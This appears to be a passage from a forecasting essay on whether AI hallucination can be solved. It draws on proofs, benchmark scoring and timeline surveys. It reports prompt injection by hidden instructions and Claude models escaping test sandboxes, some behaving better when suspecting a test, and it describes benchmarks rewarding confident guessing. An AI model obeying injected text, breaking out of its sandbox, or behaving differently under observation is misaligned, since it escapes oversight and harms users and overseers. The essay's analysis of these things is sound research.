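Some of the assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice. Real training text contains errors, people can state a fact in many ways, and users ask questions unlike those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect each of these to raise the error rate. The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more restrictive, because it fits birthdays and what people ate for lunch but not the many facts that can be worked out from others.

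Calibration matters most for a forecast, because developers can change it. The model gives some statements a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is the difference between their share of the training source and their share of the model's own writing. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because if the shares differed, scaling those statements' probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. Post-training has other objectives, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training but less so afterward.

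This exposes a gap in Raza Habib's 2024 argument that developers only had to preserve the base model's calibration. A base model that samples its text from well-calibrated probabilities still makes up birthdays. To stop, it would have to abstain when its confidence is low, and its output would then differ from the text it was trained on.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but finished products still hallucinate, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how the field scores models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's confidence. A model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.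 The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model the scoring rule along with the question. The rule sets a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model answers and is right with probability *p*, its average score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*.

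At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses the same rule with a penalty of 1 point, so answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%. High-stakes uses need much larger penalties. For answering to be worthwhile only above 99.9% confidence, a test would have to deduct 999 points per error.

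Kalai and colleagues illustrate the incentive by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with its ordinary questions and then with an instruction to always guess.

| Model | Instructions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

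A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first on the ordinary test, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was only slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so its low error rate on the ordinary test came almost entirely from declining to answer.

The same paper tests a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42% and wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. Many users would accept lower accuracy for this reduction in wrong answers, but a company competing on accuracy would not. When the questions came with a stated penalty of 1 point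 per error, the method raised the scores of all four models tested.

These results show that scoring changes which model looks better, but not that it is the main reason models hallucinate. A company can reward abstention in training regardless of how public leaderboards score it, and the recent drop in hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience suggests that some have. Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI, which benefits if readers blame hallucination more on the tests than on the models.

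The incentive account is still fairly good news for a forecaster, since companies could agree on new scoring rules faster than they could make a scientific breakthrough. But stating the rules was not enough for the four models tested in February 2026. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, and without the double-checking method, they all scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always said "I don't know" would have done.

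### The argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) ask whether any computer program could answer every possible question correctly. They imagine a world where every input has exactly one correct output, and they count a model as hallucinating if it still gets at least one input wrong no matter how long it trains.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It numbers all the possible questions and all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. It then defines the correct answers so that they contradict model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on. If model 1 answers "yes" to question 1, the correct answer is "no." Every model is therefore wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof defines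 the correct answer to question n as one that none of models 1 through n gives.

The proof is valid, but it uses a set of correct answers constructed to contradict the models. It shows that for any model there is some possible world in which it errs. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real one. That step is much weaker than the proof, because real facts such as birthdays and chemical symbols were not chosen to contradict a model.

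The paper's list of specific hard tasks is better evidence about real systems. One task is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. At length 50 there are about a quadrillion strings, too many for any existing model to write out. Another is to decide whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, follows from another. No program can do this correctly in every case. These limits are real, but people who complain about hallucination rarely have such tasks in mind.

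Later papers extend the argument. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies it to models of any size and at any stage of training, and calls hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional." *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that there is a single set of correct answers on which every model errs infinitely often, whatever its design or training data. But as the title indicates, these errors can still be rare, like those of the program that errs only on square-numbered outputs.

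According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, how often a program must make errors depends on the task. The paper considers a program that sees valid sentences from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. If the possible languages can be put in a numbered list, some program succeeds after only finitely many mistakes. For richer collections of languages, success requires a permanent error rate. Each increase in the permitted rate makes success possible for more collections, but for some it is impossible whatever the rate. Nobody has shown where human factual knowledge would fall on this scale, so the result gives no minimum error rate for chatbots.

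### Whether the proofs survive abstention

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would find it useful.

Their own lower bound allows for abstention only in base models that say "I don't know" about as often as their training text does, so adding abstentions to that text would not remove the errors. A post-trained model can abstain more often. Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and the model abstains whenever it needs a fact it never saw. Everything it writes is then a statement it rates as likely, compared with about 80% of the source text. The gap between those shares, δ, is about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate and reduces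 the lower bound to zero.

The computability argument depends on whether an abstention counts as an error. It does under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, since "I don't know" is not the one correct output. But in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any unseen question will hallucinate in some formal world, though again that may not be the actual world. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) avoids this concession by treating silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. That is a reasonable standard for usefulness, but failing to complete a task is different from stating a falsehood.

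*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes what remains as a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. In the logic task, for example, a program can search for a proof that one statement follows from another, answer "yes" if it finds one, and abstain if it runs out of time. It will never be wrong, but it will leave some questions unanswered however much time it gets.

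To abstain well, a model has to identify the questions it can't answer reliably, which may be easier than learning the missing facts. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate whether its answer would be right. That estimate can be wrong. If a model answers only when its confidence is at least 99%, up to 1% of its answers will still be false, even if its confidence is well calibrated.

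### Whether they survive looking things up

Search weakens the statistical bound because a fact that was missing from training may be on a web page. But it can't help with a birthday that nobody has published, and accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing. Search also doesn't fix errors of reasoning. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK," which has one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and got it right, so this kind of error can have a different technical fix.

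Xu and colleagues say that their theorem covering all computable models doesn't apply to a model that gets outside information about the truth, though they leave open how well this would work at scale. A calculator wouldn't be enough, because a model with a calculator is still a program, and someone could define a truth that contradicts the combined system. The argument fails if the model has a reference source that contains the correct answers, because any truth defined to contradict the model would also contradict the source.

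### How likely "never" is

If solving hallucination means building a general-purpose chatbot that makes no false statements, forecasters should assign a substantial probability to its never being solved. No theorem rules out such a chatbot if it may abstain. But every answer it gave would have to be certain to be correct, across questions that nobody can list in advance, and the only clear example of a model that never errs answers a fixed set of questions. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that nobody will ever build a useful model of this kind can't give more than a 40% chance that one will be built by any particular date.

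If "solved" means making fewer errors than a careful expert, the proofs give little reason for pessimism. People can't know an unpublished birthday either, and they also have to choose between guessing and admitting ignorance. The theorems don't show that models must be worse than experts at that choice.

"Never" is even less likely if hallucinations only have to be rare enough for ordinary use. Even the example criteria for the four-to-five-year claim let a model abstain on up to 40% of the questions. None of these proofs rules out meeting those criteria, though a model might still fail to do so by 2031.

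## How long other AI safety problems have stayed open

No proof rules out making hallucination rare, but a forecaster can't estimate from that how long the work will take. The history of other AI safety problems gives some idea. Nobody has fully solved any of the best-known ones, though they have stayed open for different reasons.

### Adversarial examples in image recognition

In 2013, researchers described how to make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would barely notice. They called these altered images adversarial examples. A model's accuracy on them is called its adversarial robustness, or robust accuracy.

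The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its full range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every model it lists. An ordinary classifier on the leaderboard correctly labels 94.8% of unaltered photographs but 0% of altered ones, where random guessing would get 10%.

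The table shows the highest robust accuracy that any model had reached by each year, and the same model's accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 66.6% (no gain) | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
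| 2025 to mid-2026 | 73.7% (no new entries) | 93.7% |

Robust accuracy, which forecasters made formal predictions about in 2021, rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 but by only 8 points over the next four years. Someone extending the recent trend at the end of 2020 would have predicted 90% by early 2023, but the best model of 2023 reached 71%. The projection that a model could meet the example criteria for hallucination in 2028 extrapolates in the same way from an even shorter record.

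Some of the apparent progress was not real. RobustBench lists four defenses from 2019 and 2020 that score below 1.5% under its attacks, and one scores exactly 0%, the same as a model with no defense. Scores near the top of the leaderboard can also be too high. A model from June 2024 scored 75.3% on the standard attacks, which would have been the record, but a further attack cut its score to 73.1%.

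Robust models are also less accurate when nobody is attacking them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares them with the best ordinary classifiers, which label 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The leading robust model gets 93.7%, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Across all the robust models, the average gap is 12 percentage points, but it falls to 7.6 when the paper compares each one with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, so part of the gap comes from differences in design. A company that expects few attacks may reasonably choose the ordinary model, which weakens the commercial incentive to solve the problem.

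The current record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which also estimated how much existing methods could improve with more computation. The team trained models of several sizes on different amounts of computer-generated images, measured their robustness, and fitted curves that could be extended to much larger computing budgets. The curves level off near 90%. From a small test, the team estimated that people would also get only about 90% of the altered images right, because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that it no longer fits its label. A perfect score is therefore impossible, and about 90% would be a sensible criterion for "solved".

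Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record-setting model used more than 10²¹. Human level could therefore require up to a billion times more computation, which could take thirty years to reach even if researchers doubled the computation every year. The team concludes that real progress will require better training methods and model designs. That makes the date much harder to predict, because a scaling curve can't show when someone will have a new idea.

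The record has not improved since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 model first, and Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entry newer than 2024. The lack of any new entries makes the stalled record weaker evidence of difficulty, because researchers have probably moved to other problems rather than tried and failed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a shift in the field toward attacks on language models. Still, the problem is thirteen years old and remains unsolved even in this version, which specialists call a toy problem.

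### Prompt injection

Someone can hide instructions in an email or web page so that a language model reading it for a user will follow them. This attack has been called prompt injection since 2022.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. In SQL injection, an older attack, a website's database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by marking the text as data that the database must never execute. A language model has no such division between data and commands, because it receives its developer's instructions and outside material as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. The post therefore advises developers to limit what a hijacked model could do, and to consider not using a language model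 where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, and websites became safer only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. A safety problem can evidently last in real products for many years after someone finds a complete technical fix.

Two weeks after that post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams that target people. The admission is more credible because OpenAI makes the web-browsing agent it describes and so had a commercial reason to sound more confident.

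The company was more optimistic about reducing the risk. It had built an automated attacker to search its agent for weaknesses and was training the agent to resist the attacks it found. Its stated aim is for users to trust the agent as they would a highly competent, security-conscious colleague. This is a weaker meaning of "solved," since even careful colleagues sometimes fall for scams.

Specialists were no more hopeful about a complete fix in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organization OWASP, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at a conference that year. He said two popular rules for limiting the damage were helpful but incomplete.

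In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack. This may be because a large collection can contain the same attack many times, so the model sees more examples but little more variety. If so, the number of attacks a company has found and trained against is a poor measure of its progress.

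### OpenAI's four-year goal for superintelligence

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI set an unusually explicit deadline by giving a new team four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. The company said its existing methods would not be enough because they rely on people being able to judge the AI's work. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI system as good at alignment research as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

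This was a goal rather than a forecast. OpenAI called it "incredibly ambitious" and said that success was not guaranteed. It was optimistic but gave no probability. Unlike most of the executives who predicted an end to hallucination, though, OpenAI partly defined success. The team would have to convince the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. OpenAI did not specify how many people would have to agree, but it could not meet the standard just by announcing that it had succeeded.

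OpenAI also promised to give the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote that this was probably more than humanity had ever spent on alignment research, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

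Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. All six said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. One said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or very little until the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

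The deadline is July 2027, so the goal has not formally failed. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI said in September 2026 it did not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that do the same. A company that could align systems much smarter than people would probably know how to do this safely, so success in the next seven months looks very unlikely.

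This history is weak evidence of how hard alignment is, because nobody spent the planned four years or the planned computing power on it. It is still relevant to forecasting, because anyone who predicts that a team will solve a problem in four years is also predicting that the team will exist for that long, that its leaders will stay, and that the company will keep paying for the work. An estimate based only on the technical problem leaves out these risks.

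### A capability goal from the same company

OpenAI did better with a goal for its AI's capabilities. In October 2025, Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI has since said it met the first goal on time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The company described the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

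OpenAI chose this goal, defined it and judged the result from its own data, which show a large increase in the use of AI agents for research. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that agents rarely did high-level planning. Human interns need help too, so these figures don't contradict the announcement. But OpenAI might have missed the goal if it had defined "intern-level" as working for a day without help.

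The contrast between the intern goal and the superalignment goal doesn't prove that capability goals are easier to meet than safety goals. Altman set the intern goal only eleven months ahead, when OpenAI could already see what its agents could do, and he called the two research goals the "core thrust" of its research program. The superalignment team had a much longer deadline and struggled to get chips. Isolating the effect of working on safety would require a safety goal with a similar deadline and similar support.

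### Anthropic's interpretability goal

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces its answers. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He gave no numbers for "reliably" or "most," and "by 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is only weeks away, or the end.

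Anthropic already uses interpretability in its safety checks. Its November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 combined interpretability research with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A careful company would want more than one check even if interpretability worked well, so the use of several methods doesn't show that interpretability is failing.

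Anthropic's continued uncertainty about its models is a better sign that the goal is still unmet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, published in September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low," up from "very low." It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A tool that reliably found most problems should have removed much of that uncertainty. If the deadline is the end of 2027, though, Anthropic has another year.

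### Average-case and worst-case requirements

Adversarial examples and prompt injection are hard to solve partly because a solution has to work even on inputs that an attacker has chosen in order to break it. This worst-case requirement is stricter than an average-case one, which only limits how often a system fails on typical inputs. Rando and colleagues accept that language models may be improving in the average case, but argue that they have barely improved in the worst case.

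If an AI agent resists 99.9% of attempts to hijack it, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer makes the agent ten times harder to hijack, that chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts brings it back to 63%. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from failures and can reuse one success against many people.

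Most people who ask a chatbot a question are not trying to make it state a falsehood, so if it hallucinates in 0.1% of answers to typical questions, that rate does not rise because someone is searching for the questions it gets wrong. This is a good reason to expect developers to make hallucination rare enough for ordinary use before they stop prompt injection. But if "solved" means that a model never hallucinates, hallucination is also a worst-case problem, and the slow progress on adversarial examples is a much closer comparison.

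### How the target moves

A problem can also stay open because its definition changes. Machine unlearning began as the task of making a model behave as if it had never seen a particular training example, and researchers found exact solutions. With language models, the task became removing whole subjects, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, while keeping the rest of the model's knowledge of biology. Rando and colleagues note that nobody can define this task in terms of particular training examples, and that a model may still contain knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs. A forecast that researchers would solve unlearning could therefore have been correct for the original task even though the current one is unsolved.

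The robustness problem also changed. For image classifiers, researchers could limit how much each pixel changed and count how many images were mislabeled. For chatbots, an attacker can write almost anything, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Rando and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers have stopped working on artificial problems and are now attempting the real ones. Even so, a deadline set for the old problem would be little help in predicting when the new one will be solved.

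The term "hallucination" has expanded in meaning too, but work on the problem may be less vulnerable than alignment research to losing staff or money. Customers encounter false answers every day, so a company that neglected the problem could lose business, while few customers would notice if it cut a team working on systems that don't yet exist.

### Failures that fell quickly

Some safety failures have become much rarer within months. Anthropic tests whether its models will break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep them away from other files and systems. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave the models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop from 21% to 3.1%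 took about ten weeks.

This is strong evidence that developers can quickly reduce a specific failure once they can measure it. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience have recently fallen at a similar speed. In both cases, developers had a metric to improve and could test each new model on it.

But 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56 escapes, and the test measures average-case behavior, since Anthropic picks the scenarios in advance. Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behavior harder to predict, and it still rated the overall risk as low rather than very low.

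### Why famous problems give a biased sample

Adversarial examples, prompt injection and superintelligence alignment are well known partly because they are still unsolved. When developers fix a failure within a few months, few people write histories of it, and it may never get a name.

Surveying only open problems can greatly overstate how many problems are slow to solve. Suppose researchers identify ten new safety problems every year, of which nine take one year to solve and one takes twenty. After a few decades, about nine quick problems and twenty slow ones will be open at any time. Slow problems will then make up 69% of open problems, although they are only 10% of all problems identified. A list of famous problems is probably even more skewed, because problems that last longer have more time to become famous.

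The thirteen years that adversarial examples have stayed open are therefore a poor guide to how long a new safety problem will take. They may be more relevant to hallucination, which has already outlasted several predicted deadlines. In the simplified example, any problem still open after its first year must be one of the slow ones. Real problems don't divide so neatly, and error rates have recently been falling fast, but hallucination is clearly not one of the problems that developers fixed so early that they never got a name.

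## Researchers' predictions and surveys about AI milestones

Few people have predicted when an AI safety problem will be solved. But AI researchers have been predicting since the 1950s when machines will play chess, prove theorems or match human intelligence, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Making a system more capable is different work from making it reliable, but these predictions concern the same technology and come from people who know it well.

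### Simon, Newell and Minsky

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions with ten-year deadlines in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They took the inside view and had some reason for confidence, because their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics.

| Prediction for 1968 | When it came true |
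|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules exclude it | 1997, if beating the champion counts: IBM's Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996, on a generous reading: a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics value | Arguably the 1990s, when David Cope's program composed pieces that some listeners took for Bach |
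| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Not yet |

All four predictions missed their deadline. Chess took 39 years and the theorem 38, nearly four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. These two results are too little evidence for multiplying experts' estimates by four, because both predictions came from the same pair in the same paper. The prediction about psychology may never come true, in which case no multiplier would correct it.

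Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and Minsky's vaguer one had passed by 1997 even if a generation is thirty years. Neither gave a probability, so nobody can tell how overconfident they were.

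Like the predictions about hallucination, these early predictions are a selective sample, because they are famous largely for failing so badly. They show that leading experts can be wrong by decades, but not how often they were.

### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

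Hospitals still employ radiologists. An opinion piece on Townhall, which argues against heavy regulation of AI, cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades. The piece also quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton called his prediction "way early." He said he had assumed that if AI made radiologists faster, hospitals would need fewer of them, but cheaper readings led to more scans. He had also assumed that all radiologists worked like a former student of his, who only interpreted scans and "never talked to people."

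Neither explanation is about how fast the technology improved. Hinton says AI is now taking over the narrow task he had in mind, and that regulators have approved about a hundred systems for interpreting scans. His date for the technology was too early, perhaps by only a few years, but what he inferred from it about the number of jobs would have been wrong whatever the date.

A prediction about hallucination can fail in the same two ways. Law firms might keep checking every citation long after models have almost stopped inventing them, so lawyers still checking in 2031 would not prove that the models were still unreliable. People may also stop checking before the models are reliable enough. Resolution criteria for a technical problem should therefore measure the models' errors, not how people respond to them.

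### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 published statements about the future of AI, made between 1950 and 2012, rather than relying on famous anecdotes. Two researchers had collected the statements for the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of the 257, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year, which took some judgment when the speaker had given a range or only a latest date, and recorded whether the speaker was an expert.

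More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The share was roughly the same for experts and non-experts, and for newer predictions and old ones that had already failed. If expertise in AI helped people predict when human-level AI would arrive, the experts' predictions should have differed from everyone else's.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander describes Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away. He argues that forecasts cluster there because thirty years sounds reasonable to someone with no real idea. It is soon enough to interest the audience, but late enough that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check. "Four to five years" may work similarly for an executive, since it is soon enough to interest investors but far enough off that nobody expects results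 this year. This is only a guess about motives, but it would explain why forecasts can keep putting a milestone the same number of years away as time passes.

The 95 predictions can't show that experts are useless at forecasting human-level AI. It had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due by then had failed, and there were no successes to compare with the failures. If it does arrive, someone who said "twenty years" twenty years earlier will have been right, however many people had said the same before. Many predictions in the sample are still open, since one made in 2012 with a horizon of 15 to 25 years falls due between 2027 and 2037. The sample also contains only published statements that the collectors found, which probably leaves out many researchers who declined to name a date.

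### Asking thousands of researchers

A survey avoids part of this problem by inviting every researcher in a defined group, including those who would never volunteer a prediction. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the same survey four times. The 2016 and 2022 surveys invited people who had recently published at two leading AI conferences, and the surveys since then have covered six publication venues.

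The participant numbers below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The last two columns give the years by which the researchers as a group thought it 50% likely that machines could do every task and every occupation, respectively, better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
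| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

When at least 79% of the people invited don't answer, those who do may have unusual opinions. AI Impacts has taken several steps to reduce this risk, such as describing the topic in the 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress and paying respondents $50. Its *FAQ* says that response rates of around 10% are to be expected for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates.

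The remaining imbalances probably make the dates slightly too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who responded expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents. Staff at the leading AI companies are the people most likely to have seen unreleased models. Portfolio notes that they are probably underrepresented too, because their companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

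### How thousands of answers become one date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains the method used in the 2023 survey. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time. It then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

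The year when the average forecast reaches 50% can be one that hardly anyone believes in. Suppose one researcher is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2040, and another is certain of 2080. The average of their forecasts jumps to 50% in 2040 and stays there until 2080, so reporting only "2040" would hide their disagreement.

Researchers disagree widely about when AI will automate all human work. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the 2023 survey questions about tasks and occupations to find the chance each researcher gave to full automation by 2048. A quarter of them put it below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Yet when AI Impacts asked researchers how much they disagreed with a typical colleague about when AI will be able to do every task, only 10% said "a lot", so many seem not to know how unusual their own view is.

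Different ways of combining the same answers also give different dates. Adamczewski used the median instead of the average and merged the questions about tasks and occupations, which moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. He is very unsure that the median is the better choice. He is more confident in recommending a range, and suggests saying that researchers think full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. Newspapers tend to prefer a single year, and he found that the earlier date for tasks gets far more coverage than the later date for occupations.

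### How the wording changes the date

In all four surveys, the predicted date for occupations is at least 56 years later than the date for tasks. This gap is hard to justify, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues can't fully explain why researchers gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to predict when four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some researchers may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although both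 questions were only about what would be feasible.

Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a date or a probability. AI Impacts asked a random half of the researchers for the year by which a milestone would be 50% likely, and the other half for its probability by a fixed year. The two halves should agree, but Adamczewski shows that they differed widely in 2023. Researchers asked for a date typically gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically put the chance at 30% within 20 years, and at 50% only within 40 years.

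Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces more accurate answers, so they give the two equal weight. The difference matters for predictions about hallucination because journalists nearly always ask executives "how long?" If executives respond to wording as the surveyed researchers did, an executive who answers "five years" might also put the probability of a fix within five years well below 50%. An interviewer who wants a usable forecast should ask both questions and compare the answers.

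Alexander argues that most researchers don't have a settled view for the survey to measure. Many work on a particular problem, such as helping robot arms assemble cars, and may never have thought about when machines will do everything. They come up with an answer on the spot, so small cues can change it a lot.

### A 13-year shift in one year

The date by which surveyed researchers predicted AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then jumped thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on more publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

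Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. The answers changed most for the most distant and least defined question, which fits Alexander's view that those answers have little basis.

All three revisions since 2016 have moved the date for every task earlier. A group that used all the available evidence each time would be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so the pattern suggests that researchers have been slow to take in the speed of progress. However, three revisions are few, and the first was too small to mean much. Between 2016 and 2024, the estimated wait for this milestone fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18.

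### Scoring the milestones

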